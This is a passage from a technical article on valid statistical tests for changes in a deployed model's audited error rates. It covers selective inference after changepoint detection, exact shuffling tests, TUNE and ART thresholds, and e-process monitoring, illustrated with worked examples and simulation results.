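The cut-off depends on both the log and the detector, and the competing date that sets it is often the neighbouring one. In the strong case, the error rate is 5% before 4 June and 6.95% after it. If the rest of the log is in line with these levels, binary segmentation roughly assigns a day at the boundary to whichever level is closer to that day's rate, so the dividing line is about the midpoint, 5.975%.

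Suppose the first day of the later window had 24 errors in 400 responses, or 6.0%, barely above the midpoint. If the shift were 0.05 points smaller, that day's rate would equal the midpoint, and with any smaller shift the detector would date the change one day later. The cut-off is therefore about 1.90 points, and the selective p-value for a shift of 1.95 points is about 0.65. If the same day had had 28 errors, with the window's average unchanged, the alternative of dating the change one day later would not have produced a cut-off above zero.

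So four errors on a single day can make a clear regression look like no change. The test is still valid, because it produces no more false positives than it should, but it discards good evidence by conditioning on the exact date of the detected change. That date has little to do with whether the model became worse, and the team doesn't care whether the change came on 4 or 5 June.

### Finding the region for penalised segmentation

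Penalised segmentation chooses all its changepoints together rather than in steps, so Jewell and colleagues compare the lowest cost of any segmentation that includes 4 June with the lowest cost of any that leaves it out. The detector reports 4 June for every value of φ at which the first cost is no higher than the second. Both costs are piecewise quadratic in φ. A dynamic programming algorithm, which builds the best segmentation of a long series from those of shorter ones, finds all the pieces without trying values of φ one by one.

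Their supplement works through an example with six observations, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. The detector minimizes half the squared misfit plus a penalty of 0.5 for each changepoint. A change after the third observation fits perfectly, so the total is just the 0.5 penalty. With no changepoint, every observation is 0.5 away from the mean of 1.5, and the total is 0.75. The detector therefore reports the change.

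With windows of two observations, the observed shift is 1. As φ falls from 1 toward 0, the values in the two windows get closer, and a changepoint between them becomes less worthwhile. The detector stops reporting the changepoint when φ drops below 0.72 and reports it again only when φ is below −1.58. These thresholds are not symmetric around zero because the two outer observations stay at 1 and 2, so a reversed shift in the middle has to be larger to be detected. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, the naive p-value for this series would be 0.0009 and the selective p-value would be 0.055.

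Duy, Toda and colleagues (2020) compute the region differently in *Computing Valid p-value for Optimal Changepoint by Selective Inference using Dynamic Programming*. The loss for each possible segmentation is a quadratic function of φ. Their algorithm traces the lowest of these curves along the whole line, discarding segmentations that can never have the lowest loss.

Both calculations are fast enough for a daily log. Jewell and colleagues provide an R package, ChangepointInference, that carries out the tests, and they report that penalised segmentation of 1,000 points takes about 15 seconds. Binary segmentation takes longer because it involves many inequalities.

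### Gaining power by conditioning on less

The earliest of these tests conditioned on more than necessary. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection and Other Generalized Lasso Problems* (Hyun, G'Sell and Tibshirani, 2016) introduced the approach for the fused lasso, a detector that penalises the size of each jump. The 2018 paper extended it to binary segmentation and two variants. Its basic test compares the observed log only with logs in which the detector reports the same locations and directions of change, in the same order. The region is then a single interval, and a short formula gives the p-value.

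This convenience reduces the test's power. Suppose a three-step search reports 4 June first if the shift exceeds 1.80 points, but reports 10 April first and 4 June second if the shift is between 1.02 and 1.80. The order doesn't matter to the team's question, but a test that conditions on the order must use 1.80 as the cut-off, which raises the p-value of the strong case from 0.0017 to 0.28.

Duy and colleagues give an example in which the extra conditioning does even more damage. Both detectors they tried reported the same six changepoints in a simulated series. At two of the real changes, the test that conditioned on order and direction gave p-values of 0.999 and 1.0. Their own test, which conditions only on the locations, gave 3 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1 × 10⁻¹⁵. On 1,000 realistic DNA profiles from tumours, each with two known changes, their test confirmed 75% of the changes that the detector had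 located correctly. With the extra conditioning, the figure for the same detector was only 24%.

Jewell and colleagues stopped conditioning on the order and direction for binary segmentation as well. With fixed windows, they went further and conditioned on a single location. The table compares the versions on their 2,000 DNA measurements, where penalised segmentation and binary segmentation each reported 38 changepoints.

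| Detector and null hypothesis | Conditions on | Significant, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary segmentation, no change between neighbouring changepoints | All locations, order and directions | 15 |
| Binary segmentation, no change between neighbouring changepoints | All locations | 26 |
| Binary segmentation, no change within fixed windows | One location | 25 |
| Penalised segmentation, no change within fixed windows | One location | 27 |

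The top two rows are the only pair that differ solely in the conditioning, and the difference between them accounts for nearly all of the gain. Nobody knows which of the 38 changes are real, so the counts can't show that the additional discoveries are correct, and the evidence for that comes from simulations.

### Redrawing the scatter inside the windows

Even a test that conditions on only one location fixes all 199 numbers in the remainder. Carrington and Fearnhead (2024), in *Improving Power by Conditioning on Less in Post-selection Inference for Changepoints*, observe that this is more than necessary. If the null hypothesis is that the error rate was constant throughout the 20 days, the only unknowns are that constant rate and the rates outside the windows. The test must fix the values for the 180 days outside the windows and the average of the 20 inside, but it can let the other 18 numbers,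 which describe the scatter within each window, vary randomly.

No formula gives the resulting p-value, so they approximate it by simulation. The computer replaces the scatter inside the windows with fresh random noise, leaves everything else alone, and calculates the truncation region for the new series. It repeats this until there are N series, including the real one. For series j, let wⱼ be the probability that φ falls in that series' region and pⱼ the selective p-value calculated from that region. The combined p-value is the weighted average

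p = (w₁p₁ + … + w_N p_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N).

For the weak case, the real log has a cut-off of 1.02 points, which gives w = 0.036 and p = 0.34. Suppose two redrawn series have cut-offs of 0.75 and 1.50 points. The lower cut-off gives w = 0.124 and p = 0.10. The higher one gives w = 0.002 and p = 1, because the detector would report the date only for shifts larger than the one observed. The average of the three p-values, weighted by w, is 0.16. The series with the lowest cut-off has the most weight because the detector reports the date most readily in it, and the series with the highest cut-off barely affects the average.

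This averaging probably helps most with the problem of the neighbouring date. The method redraws the scatter in the daily counts, including whether a boundary day had 24 errors or 28, so a near-tie in the real log no longer determines the result alone.

Carrington and Fearnhead prove that the simulated p-value is valid for any N, even N = 2, provided that the real log is one of the N series. When nothing has changed, the real log is itself a random draw from logs in which the detector reported the date. If we know the N versions of the scatter but not which one is real, the chance that a particular one is real is proportional to its weight w. The weighted average is then exactly the probability of a shift at least as large as the observed one. This argument fails if the computer uses only redrawn series. In Carrington and Fearnhead's simulations, the p-values are then no longer uniform, and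 a noticeable share of them equal 1.

They also prove that no valid test that fixes the same information has more power than the ideal version with unlimited draws. The result assumes that any real change is a single step exactly at the reported date and is equally likely to be up or down. If the reported date is off by a few days, this assumption fails, but the p-value remains valid.

The p-value depends on random numbers, so two analysts can get different results from the same log. The team should fix N and the random seed before running the test. Otherwise, an analyst could rerun it until p falls below 0.05, which would be another unrecorded search.

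Another way to gain power is to add a little random noise to the data before running the detector, then average over that noise in the test. In Hyun and colleagues' simulations, noise with a fifth of the data's standard deviation made the tests noticeably more powerful and hardly impaired detection. A team would have to build this into its monitoring beforehand, since it can't add the noise after the detector has run.

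### How the tests perform

Jewell and colleagues simulated datasets of 2,000 observations with 50 randomly placed changepoints, where the mean alternated between 0 and δ. They varied δ from 0 to 4 times the noise's standard deviation and simulated 100 datasets for each value. When δ was 0, there were no changes to find, but the detectors still reported about 50. Ordinary z-tests at these points gave far too many small p-values for every detector. All the selective tests gave uniform p-values, as they should when there is no change.

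In simulations with real changes, a true changepoint counted as detected if the nearest reported changepoint was within two observations of it and had a p-value below 0.05. For binary segmentation, each reduction in conditioning increased power substantially. Penalised segmentation that conditioned on one location did best overall. The simulation made the task easier by supplying the true number of changes and the true σ, neither of which a monitoring team knows.

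The study also tried splitting the data, running the detector on the odd-numbered observations and an ordinary z-test on the even-numbered ones. Splitting is valid but found fewer of the changes, mainly because the detector had only half the data to search. Hyun and colleagues found the same in series of 200 points with two changes, where splitting lost most of its power at the detection stage. This loss matters to a team designing its monitoring, but much less to one that already has an alarm from the full dashboard and graded responses that the dashboard never used.

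Redrawing the scatter let the test confirm even more true changes. Carrington and Fearnhead simulated datasets of 1,000 observations, used windows of ten observations on each side of a detected change, and corrected for testing several changepoints at once. When the data had nine true changes, the test that conditions on the full remainder confirmed 5.6 on average, and the test using ten series confirmed 7.2. When the data had one true change, the averages were 0.79 and 0.94. The chance of any false positive in a dataset was at most 2.1%. Most of the improvement came from the first ten or so series.

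These changes were large by the standards of monitoring. Each was twice the noise's standard deviation, which in the running example would be a jump of 2.2 points, larger than even the strong case. The simulations therefore provide more evidence about confirming serious regressions than doubtful ones.

On the same stretch of DNA that Jewell and colleagues used, redrawing raised the number of significant changepoints from 15 to 27 out of 38, with binary segmentation, ten-point windows and a correction for multiple tests. (This 15 comes from the test that conditions on one location and matches the 15 in the table above only by coincidence.) Carrington and Fearnhead also ran a moving-window method for comparison, which found 45 significant changes in these data. The segmentation methods had perhaps been set to report too few changes, and a selective test can confirm only changes that its detector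 has reported.

The most useful check compares the tests' results with independent evidence. The published version of Hyun and colleagues' paper examines DNA from four cell lines whose chromosomes an earlier study had inspected directly for abnormalities. The detector reported four changepoints in each cell line, and the selective tests found nine of the 16 significant. Their results matched the inspection except for one significant result on chromosome 9 of one cell line. The 2018 version gives p-values for a single chromosome with one real changepoint and one false one. An ordinary t-test gave the false one a p-value of 0.0005, while the selective tests gave 0.050 or 0.027, depending on their assumptions. Neither is below 0.025, the threshold after correcting for two tests, though 0.027 is close.

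None of these papers applies a selective test to the error rates of a deployed model. Their real data all come from outside AI, and nearly all are DNA measurements, though Duy and colleagues also use the yearly flow of the Nile. The mathematics applies to any series that meets its assumptions, but the power figures may not carry over. A genome has thousands of measurements and dozens of changes, while a team with a six-month log has about 200 daily rates and perhaps one change it cares about. Before relying on the test, the team can simulate logs with its own audit volume, detector and usual error rate, add a rise of the size it would act on, and count how often the selective p-value falls below 0.05.

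## Testing error counts, and tests that ignore how the shift was found

The selective tests described so far treat each daily error rate as a normal variable with a known standard deviation, but the log contains a 1 for each audited response that the grader judged wrong and a 0 for the rest. Refusals are also recorded as 0s and 1s. The normal approximation works well for common errors, but for rare ones it can make chance results look far less likely than they are. An exact test uses the 0s and 1s themselves, and it works with any detector that the team can rerun. Other tests don't use the detector at all.

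### When daily rates are close to normal

If a team audits n requests in a day and each response is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the number of errors has a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p). For 400 requests and an error rate of 5%, the mean is 20 and the variance is 19. This distribution is slightly skewed to the right, but the skew cancels in the difference between the error counts of two windows of equal size. In the strong case, where the later window has 78 more errors, the normal approximation gives a naive p-value of 0.00006 and the binomial distribution gives about 0.00007.

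Suppose the model declines only 0.1% of requests, so a ten-day window contains four refusals on average. If the earlier window has 2 refusals and the later one has 14, the rise is 4.2 standard errors, and the normal approximation gives a probability of 0.00002 for a difference this large arising by chance. The true probability is about 0.0001, five times as large. The approximation is even less accurate for single days. A day with three refusals is more than four standard deviations above the average of 0.4. A normal distribution would produce such a day about once in 50,000 days, but the binomial distribution produces one every four months.

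A detector built for normal noise will tend to report changes that never happened when the noise isn't normal. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026) cites earlier work finding that many algorithms do this, and it calls the small number of valid tests for such data problematic.

Conditioning on the detection can make the normal approximation worse. Fithian and colleagues point out that a statistic can be close to normal overall while its distribution beyond a cut-off is far from a truncated normal. A selective p-value is a ratio of two tail probabilities, and the normal approximation is least accurate in the tails. Carrington and Fearnhead are more optimistic, because the truncation region depends only on the detector and the log, so the noise distribution affects only one half of the calculation. When they simulated noise with heavier tails than the normal, the p-values remained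 approximately uniform.

Their result supports using the normal version for errors as common as 5%, but their noise had constant variance, while the variance of an error count changes with the error rate. If an earlier regression has already raised the rate from 5% to 6.95%, the standard deviation of a daily rate is 17% larger than before. A planned test that still uses the old value of 1.09 points will give a false positive 9% of the time instead of 5%. For a shift that appears to be four standard errors, the naive p-value is about ten times too small.

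Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *TUNE*, tested this problem with simulated counts whose variance equalled their mean. The selective tests by Jewell and colleagues and by Carrington and Fearnhead both confirmed false changepoints far more often than the intended 5%. So did the paper's own method, until it estimated the variance separately around each reported date. The estimate comes from the differences between neighbouring days:

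σ² ≈ (sum of squared day-to-day differences in the two windows) / (2 × (2h − 1)).

A single step in the error rate affects only one of these differences, so it hardly inflates the estimate.

### Days with different numbers of audits

Many teams audit a percentage of traffic, so busy days have more audits than quiet ones. If the true error rate is p, the observed rate on a day with nₜ audits has variance p(1 − p)/nₜ. Suppose each ten-day window has seven weekdays with 520 audits each and three weekend days with 120 each, for 4,000 in total. At an error rate of 5%, the standard deviation of the daily rate is 0.96 percentage points on weekdays and 1.99 on weekend days. A detector that assumes 1.09 points every day, the value for the average of 400 audits, will find too many changes at weekends.

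The team should divide all the errors in a window by all the audits in it. This weights each day by its number of audits and keeps the standard error of the shift at 0.487 points. A plain average of the ten daily rates gives a Saturday with 120 audits as much influence as a Tuesday with 520, and the standard error rises to 0.604. The CUSUM statistic needs the same correction. If N₁ is the number of audits up to a candidate date and N₂ the number after it, then

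C(τ) = (error rate after τ − error rate up to τ) / √(p(1 − p) × (1/N₁ + 1/N₂)).

The perturbed series from the selective test also changes. To make the shift one point larger, the team raises each day's error rate in the later window by A/(A + B) points and lowers each day's rate in the earlier window by B/(A + B) points, where A and B are the numbers of audits in the earlier and later windows. All the days in a window move by the same amount because a day with more audits has a larger weight but a smaller variance. The total number of errors stays the same, and the shift remains independent of everything the test holds fixed.

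Windows of different lengths need the same treatment. For example, if a window is shortened where it would run into another reported changepoint, as Carrington and Fearnhead suggest, the test must condition on the dates of all the reported changepoints.

### An exact test by shuffling

The exact test starts from the null hypothesis that the error rate was constant over the 20 days. Suppose these days contain M audited requests and K errors. If every response is wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others, then any particular arrangement of the K errors has probability

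pᴷ × (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᴷ.

Once the total number of errors, K, is known, every arrangement of those errors is equally likely, and the probabilities no longer depend on the unknown error rate.

Without a detector, this reasoning leads to Fisher's exact test, in which the p-value is the share of all arrangements where the windows differ by at least as much as observed. It is about 0.020 in the weak case and 0.0003 in the strong one. The naive p-values of 0.012 and 0.00006 were smaller because their calculation treated the usual error rate of 5% as known. Fisher's test uses only data from the 20 days, when the overall error rate was higher, which makes chance differences larger.

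To account for the detector, the team discards every arrangement for which it would not have reported 4 June. The arrangements that survive are still equally likely, because ruling out some possibilities doesn't alter the relative chances of the others. There are far too many to list, so the team samples them:

1. Fix the window length, the measure of the shift and the number of shuffles in advance.
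2. Leave all outcomes outside the 20 days alone. Shuffle those inside at random among the 8,000 audited requests, so that each day keeps its number of audits.
3. Rerun the detector on the whole log, and keep the shuffle only if 4 June is again among the reported dates.
4. If k shuffles survive and m of them have a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, the selective p-value is (1 + m)/(1 + k).

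Each added 1 is for the real log, which also survives. Including the real log makes the p-value valid for any number of shuffles, as with Carrington and Fearnhead's redrawn series.

The test follows from a general result in Fithian and colleagues. For a large class of distributions that includes the binomial, they remove an unknown quantity by conditioning on the statistic that carries all the information about it, and they also condition on the selection event. Here the unknown quantity is the common error rate and the statistic is K. They prove that a test of this form is the most powerful unbiased test, where unbiased means that it rejects a false null hypothesis at least as often as a true one. The proof strictly covers a version that balances the two tails and sometimes decides borderline cases at random, because a discrete p-value usually can't equal 5% exactly.

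The closest published procedure comes from clinical trials. Freidling, Zhao and Gao (2024), in *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, consider a trial that tests a drug on patients with high and low genetic risk, then continues with whichever group responded better. An ordinary randomisation test reassigns patients to drug or placebo at random many times and compares the real result with the reassigned ones. Freidling and colleagues keep only the reassignments that would have led the trial to continue with the same group, and they prove that the resulting p-value is valid given that choice. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) finds that ordinary randomisation tests can have the wrong error rate if they ignore an earlier selection step. A monitoring team can't rely on random assignment as an experimenter can, so it must assume that the outcomes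 are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. This assumption fails if errors cluster in time.

The shuffling test has two advantages over the basic selective test for normal data. It fixes only the outcomes outside the windows and the total inside them, as in Carrington and Fearnhead's version, so a single day at the boundary can't decide the result. It also needs no formula for the truncation region, so the detector can choose its number of changepoints from the data, or be a neural network, provided the team can rerun exactly the same procedure on every shuffle.

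The main drawback is computing time. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 survivors. If the detector picks the same date in one shuffle out of 500, the team needs about 9,500 shuffles to get 19 survivors and 500,000 to get 1,000. Freidling and colleagues also offer a faster method, which moves in small steps from one surviving arrangement to another. Neither method helps if hardly any arrangements survive, because the p-value can then take only a few values, and the smallest may be well above 0.05.

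### Six outcomes

Suppose, for example, that the log consists of six audited responses, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the detector reports the split with the largest CUSUM statistic. If we leave out σ, the statistic is 1.22 at the middle split, 0.87 one place to either side, and 0.55 at the two outermost splits, so the detector picks the middle one.

Three errors can fall among six responses in 20 ways. Only 000111 and 111000 put all three errors in one half, so Fisher's two-sided p-value for either sequence is 2/20 = 0.1.

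In the other 18 arrangements, each half has one or two errors, and the statistic at the middle is only 0.41. The statistic after the first response is always 0.55, whether that response is a 0 or a 1, so the detector never picks the middle in these arrangements. It picks the middle only for 000111 and 111000, which both have the largest possible difference between halves, so the selective p-value is 2/2 = 1. The test can add no evidence beyond the detection itself, because the detector's choice of the middle already implies that one half is all errors and the other has none.

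Some evidence remains when the log is longer. The table repeats the calculation for logs in which all the correct responses come before all the errors.

| Log | Possible arrangements | Detector picks the middle | Fisher's p-value | Selective p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, then 3 errors | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 5 correct, then 5 errors | 252 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| 7 correct, then 7 errors | 3,432 | 214 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |

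With ten responses, the detector also picks the middle in 18 arrangements with one stray outcome in each half. The observed log is more extreme than these, and that difference is the evidence that remains after detection. Conditioning makes the p-value more than ten times larger in the last two rows.

### Testing for a change anywhere

A team can also account for the search by repeating it on shuffled logs. It computes the CUSUM statistic at every date and records the largest absolute value. Then it shuffles all the outcomes in the log, finds the largest absolute value again, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of logs, including the real one, whose largest value is at least as large as the real log's.

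For 000111 this gives a p-value of 0.1, because only two of the 20 arrangements have a maximum of at least 1.22. The selective test, which doesn't count detection itself as evidence, gave 1 for the same data. This is the gain Goeman and Solari had in mind when they argued for unconditional tests.

The test is exact if the outcomes are exchangeable throughout the log. The team doesn't need to know how anyone chose the date, because the test accounts for every date. The team can use the difference between two ten-day windows as the statistic instead of the CUSUM. With this statistic and the running example's 181 candidate dates, the p-value is above 0.5 in the weak case (a rise of 1.22 points) and about 0.008 in the strong case (a rise of 1.95 points).

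But its null hypothesis is that nothing changed at any time, so a rejection does not show that anything happened on 4 June. If an update in March made the model worse, the test will probably reject because of that update. A team that already accepts that there was exactly one change, and wants to know when, can use the method in *Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026). It produces a set of dates that contains the true one with a chosen probability, assuming only that the data are exchangeable before the change and exchangeable after it. A set that runs from 30 May to 5 June would be consistent with a release on 1 June. But the method assumes that a change occurred, so it can't show that an alarm was real.

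### TUNE: one threshold for every date

TUNE, short for Thresholding Universally and Nullifying change Effect, uses the distribution of the maximum to test particular dates. Jia and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. Choose the window length h. For any date, the test statistic is the absolute difference between the two window means, divided by its standard error.
2. Simulate many logs of pure noise, find the largest statistic in each, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed.
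3. Confirm each reported changepoint whose own statistic is above the threshold.

TUNE keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. This rate is the chance of confirming at least one reported date that has no true change within its windows.

The proof has three parts. First, the dates that a detector wrongly reports are among the dates with no change nearby, so a false confirmation requires a statistic above the threshold at one of those dates. Second, if the true error rate is constant across both windows, subtracting one mean from the other cancels it. The statistic then depends only on noise, as in the simulated logs, however much the rate changed elsewhere. Third, the simulated maximum covers every date in the log, and including more dates can't lower it. None of this depends on how the date was chosen, so the guarantee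 also covers a date that an engineer picked by eye. A regression in March can't cause a false confirmation in June, as it could with the maximum test.

In the running example, the threshold corresponds to a rise of about 1.72 points, slightly less than the 1.77 that a Bonferroni correction requires. The strong case passes and the weak case fails.

TUNE assumes independent observations, and its simplest version also assumes normal noise with constant variance. For error counts, the team should use the local variance estimate described earlier. Another variant takes the largest CUSUM statistic over all splits within the 20 days. This helps when the reported date is several days off, because at least one split will still be near the true change.

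In the paper's basic simulation, each series had 500 observations, four changes and normal noise of known variance. TUNE kept the family-wise error rate at or below 5% with every detector. It confirmed more of the correctly detected changes than Jewell and colleagues' test did, and about as many as Carrington and Fearnhead's. The selective tests also stayed within 5% in most settings, but exceeded it when binary segmentation's stopping threshold was chosen from the data. Their formulas assume a fixed threshold, but many teams tune the threshold they use.

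The methods were then compared on 5,000 measurements of human DNA. The detector and the tests were run on the odd-numbered measurements, and the even-numbered ones were used to check the results. The detector reported 29 changepoints. Jewell and colleagues' test confirmed 8 of them, Carrington and Fearnhead's confirmed 19, and TUNE confirmed 23. In the even-numbered data, 21 of TUNE's 23 were also significant, which suggests that most of its additional findings were real.

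Carrington and Fearnhead reached a different result with a moving-window method that uses the same kind of statistic. In series with nine true changes, the method found 5.3 on average, while their selective test confirmed 7.2. The threshold probably explains much of the difference. They set it with a formula that is exact only for infinitely long series, and they note that such formulas converge slowly and tend to be conservative. In the running example, the equivalent formula in the TUNE paper gives a threshold of 2.00 points instead of 1.72, and the strong case would fail, so a team that uses TUNE should simulate the threshold.

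### ART: ranks instead of rates

*ART* (Aggregation based on Ranks of Transformed sequences; Cui, Geng and colleagues, 2025) removes the assumptions about the noise distribution. It first gives each observation a score using a rule that ignores the order of the data. The score can simply be the observation's value. The method then ranks the scores within each pair of windows and calculates a CUSUM statistic from the ranks. If nothing changed inside the windows, every ordering of the ranks is equally likely, whatever the distribution of the original data.

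The team therefore sets the threshold by shuffling the numbers 1 to n and repeating the calculation, 200 times by default. As with TUNE, the team confirms a reported date if that date's statistic exceeds the threshold for the maximum over all dates. Cui and colleagues prove that the family-wise error rate is then at most 5% for any detector and any sample size. This guarantee requires independent observations that have the same distribution between one change and the next.

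Cui and colleagues compared ART with Narrowest Significance Pursuit, a method that assumes normal noise, on simulated series of 300 observations with two changes and an intended family-wise error rate of 10%. Narrowest Significance Pursuit worked well when the noise was normal, but with heavy-tailed noise it reported at least one false change in about 99% of series, against about 6% for ART. With normal noise and the smaller of two step sizes, ART located almost as many of the two changes, averaging 1.88 against 1.91. In a separate test of changepoints that another detector had already reported, ART's error rate stayed below the intended 10% in every setting. One version of TUNE exceeded 10% when the noise wasn't normal or the data had many dimensions.

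Error counts have much lighter tails than the noise in these simulations, so a monitoring team stands to gain less from ART. Applying ART to individual 0s and 1s can also make a shift much harder to detect. Nearly all the values are tied, and the method breaks ties by adding a tiny random number to each score. At an error rate of 5%, this ranks the correct responses, 95% of the total, in arbitrary order, which adds noise that obscures the errors. The correlation between the rank statistic and the actual difference in error rates is √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the error rate, or 0.38 at 5%. A shift of 4.0 standard errors would on average appear as one of 1.5.

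The team should rank daily error rates instead. With about 20 errors a day, there are few ties and ranking loses little information. But every day should have the same number of audits, because rates based on 120 and 520 requests have different distributions even when the model hasn't changed. The windows also can't be very short. With five days on each side, chance alone puts the five highest rates on the same side in 0.8% of comparisons. Over nearly 200 candidate dates, this will happen so often that even the most extreme result couldn't exceed the threshold. The shuffling test is better for rare refusals, where most days have a count of zero.

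### Where the detector-free tests do better

The choice between a selective test and TUNE depends mainly on the selective test's cut-off. The table shows the smallest rise at 4 June in the running example that would be significant under each test.

| Test | Smallest significant rise |
|---|---|
| Selective test, cut-off at 1.02 points | 1.52 points |
| TUNE, simulated threshold | 1.72 points |
| Bonferroni correction over 181 dates | 1.77 points |
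| Selective test, cut-off at 1.50 points | 1.89 points |
| TUNE, threshold from the formula | 2.00 points |
| Selective test, cut-off at 1.90 points | 2.23 points |

TUNE needs a smaller rise whenever the cut-off is above about 1.3 points. The last row corresponds to the earlier example in which the detector nearly chose 5 June and the strong case had a selective p-value of about 0.65. TUNE confirms the same rise because the near-tie doesn't affect its test.

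TUNE gains this power by giving a simultaneous guarantee instead of a conditional one. Suppose the cut-off is 1.50 points. If nothing has changed, chance produces a shift that large at this date in only one comparable log in 480. In a fifth of the logs with such a shift, it also exceeds 1.72 points and TUNE confirms it. These false confirmations are rare enough that the family-wise error rate stays at 5%. A team that investigates every alarm and wants at most 5% of its false alarms to pass the test needs the selective version, but TUNE can be used to limit how often a team blames any harmless update during a 200-day period.

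A selective test is impossible if nobody recorded how the date was chosen, or if an engineer kept adjusting the detector. TUNE or ART can still give a valid answer in these cases because they allow for any choice of date. They don't allow for a choice of metric, user group or window length. If the person who noticed the jump was also looking at refusals and toxicity, the team should divide the 5% among the three metrics. This raises TUNE's threshold from 1.72 to about 1.86 points, and the strong case still passes.

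## When the alarm is raised while data are still arriving

The tests so far apply to a log whose length was fixed in advance, such as the 200 days that a team examines in a half-yearly review. A live monitor adds newly audited requests every day, recalculates its statistic, and raises an alarm once the statistic crosses a threshold. The log then ends on that day because the latest error rates were high. If an engineer runs binary segmentation on this log and calculates a selective p-value, the p-value corrects for the search over dates, but not for the rule that ended the log when the alarm was raised.

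### Stopping as selection

Suppose that every day a monitor compares the error rate over the latest ten days with the rate over the ten days before, and raises an alarm if it has risen by at least three standard errors (z ≥ 3.0). It raises its first alarm on 14 June, at z = 3.1. The selection event is then "no alarm on any earlier day, and an alarm on 14 June", and a valid conditional test must compare the log only with other logs that meet both conditions.

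A simplified calculation ignores the earlier days. If the error rate has not changed, z is at least 3.1 with probability 0.00097 and at least 3.0 with probability 0.00135, so the selective p-value is 0.00097/0.00135, or about 0.72. The naive one-sided p-value is 0.001.

Most alarms from a live monitor are like this one, because z moves in small steps. The windows on consecutive days share most of their requests, so when nothing has changed, z typically moves by about 0.55 from one day to the next. A real regression also raises z gradually, by an average of about 0.4 a day in the strong case (a rise of 1.95 points). The completed log gave z = 4.0, but a live monitor would stop after about eight days with z a little above 3, and the selective p-value would be 0.5 or more.

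Including the earlier days makes the test even less useful. Suppose z was 2.8 on 13 June. Because the windows overlap, raising the 14 June value by 0.1 in the perturbed series raises the 13 June value by 0.085. If the 14 June value were above about 3.34, the alarm would have come a day earlier. The truncation region therefore runs only from 3.0 to 3.34, and the p-value is 0.59. Within such a narrow range, z takes similar values whether or not the model has become worse. Even if the true difference between the windows were 1.95 points, a test at the 5% level would detect it only about one time in ten.

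A team can wait for fresh data, or it can use a monitor whose alarm is already a valid test.

### Two promises about false alarms

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, divide live detectors into two classes. Some bound the probability of a false alarm, the chance that the detector ever raises an alarm if nothing changes. Others bound only the average run length, the expected time until a false alarm. A detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm with probability one if nothing changes.

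If the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, an alarm lets the team reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The team needs no further correction for having looked every day.

An alarm from a detector with an average run length of 1,000 days is much weaker evidence of a real shift. For CUSUM detectors with high thresholds, the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, so the chance of a false alarm is about 18% within 200 days, 31% within a year and 67% within three years. A team with 30 separate charts like this should expect a false alarm about once a month.

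The timing of such an alarm still provides some evidence. The probability that an unchanged model would have triggered an alarm by the same day is a valid p-value. With an average run length of 1,000 days, it is about 0.02 for an alarm on day 20 and 0.18 for one on day 200. An alarm that comes after months of monitoring therefore can't be significant by this test, even if the model has just become much worse.

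Teams accept these weaker guarantees because the detectors are faster. Saha and Ramdas simulated observations with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean rose from 0 to 1. Their two detectors raised an alarm when the likelihood ratio reached 1,000. This ratio is the probability of the data if the mean is 1 divided by their probability if it is 0. One detector multiplied the ratios of all observations since monitoring began, which keeps the probability of a false alarm below 0.1%. The other, a CUSUM detector, multiplied the ratios from whichever starting point gave the largest product.

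| Detector | Average delay, change at observation 100 | Average delay, change at observation 500 |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, bounded average run length | 13 | 13 |
| Product from the start, bounded false-alarm probability | 111 | 514 |

The delays are long because the product shrinks until the change occurs. Each observation lowers its logarithm by 0.5 on average before the change and raises it by 0.5 on average afterward. If the change comes after 500 observations, the product takes about another 500 to return to its starting value and about 14 more to reach 1,000. CUSUM avoids this loss by using a later starting point.

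### Looking every day without inflating the error

The slower detector is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that a team can check as often as it likes. The usual explanation is a betting game in which a bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis on each new observation, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the bettor can't expect to gain, whatever the strategy and whenever the game stops. If the stake grows to 20, either the bettor was lucky or the hypothesis is false.

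By Ville's inequality (1939), if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. When α is 0.05, the threshold is 20. A bettor who stops on reaching 20 can't have an expected stake above 1, so the stake can reach 20 at most one time in 20.

For an error rate, let the null hypothesis be that at most 5% of responses are wrong, and let the bettor bet on 7%. Each wrong response multiplies the stake by 0.07/0.05 = 1.4, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.93/0.95 = 0.979. At a true rate of 5%, the average multiplier is exactly

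0.05 × 1.4 + 0.95 × 0.979 = 1.

A day with 28 errors in 400 responses multiplies the stake by 4.5. Two such days bring it from 1 to 20.3, which is enough to raise an alarm under a rule that has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. But a day with the usual 20 errors multiplies the stake by 0.26. If the rate stays at 5% for 100 days and then rises to 7%, the bettor needs about 90 days at the new rate to recover the earlier losses.

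The team can avoid most of this delay by dividing the stake in advance. If it plans to monitor for 200 days, it can set aside 1/200 of the stake for each day and start betting that share only when the day arrives. The combined bets are still a fair game, so the 5% guarantee holds. The share that starts on the day of the change must grow 4,000-fold to bring the total to 20, which takes about six days at an error rate of 7%. Bounding the probability of a false alarm therefore adds far less delay than the simulated delays of 111 and 514 suggest, although the delay must still grow with the length of monitoring.

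The result also depends on which error rate the bet assumes. If the true rate is 6%, a bet on 7% hardly grows and a bet on 10% shrinks. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives a similar example in which the true probability is 0.55 but the bet assumes 0.80, and the test has no power even though the null hypothesis is false. Spreading the stake over a range of possible rates remedies this.

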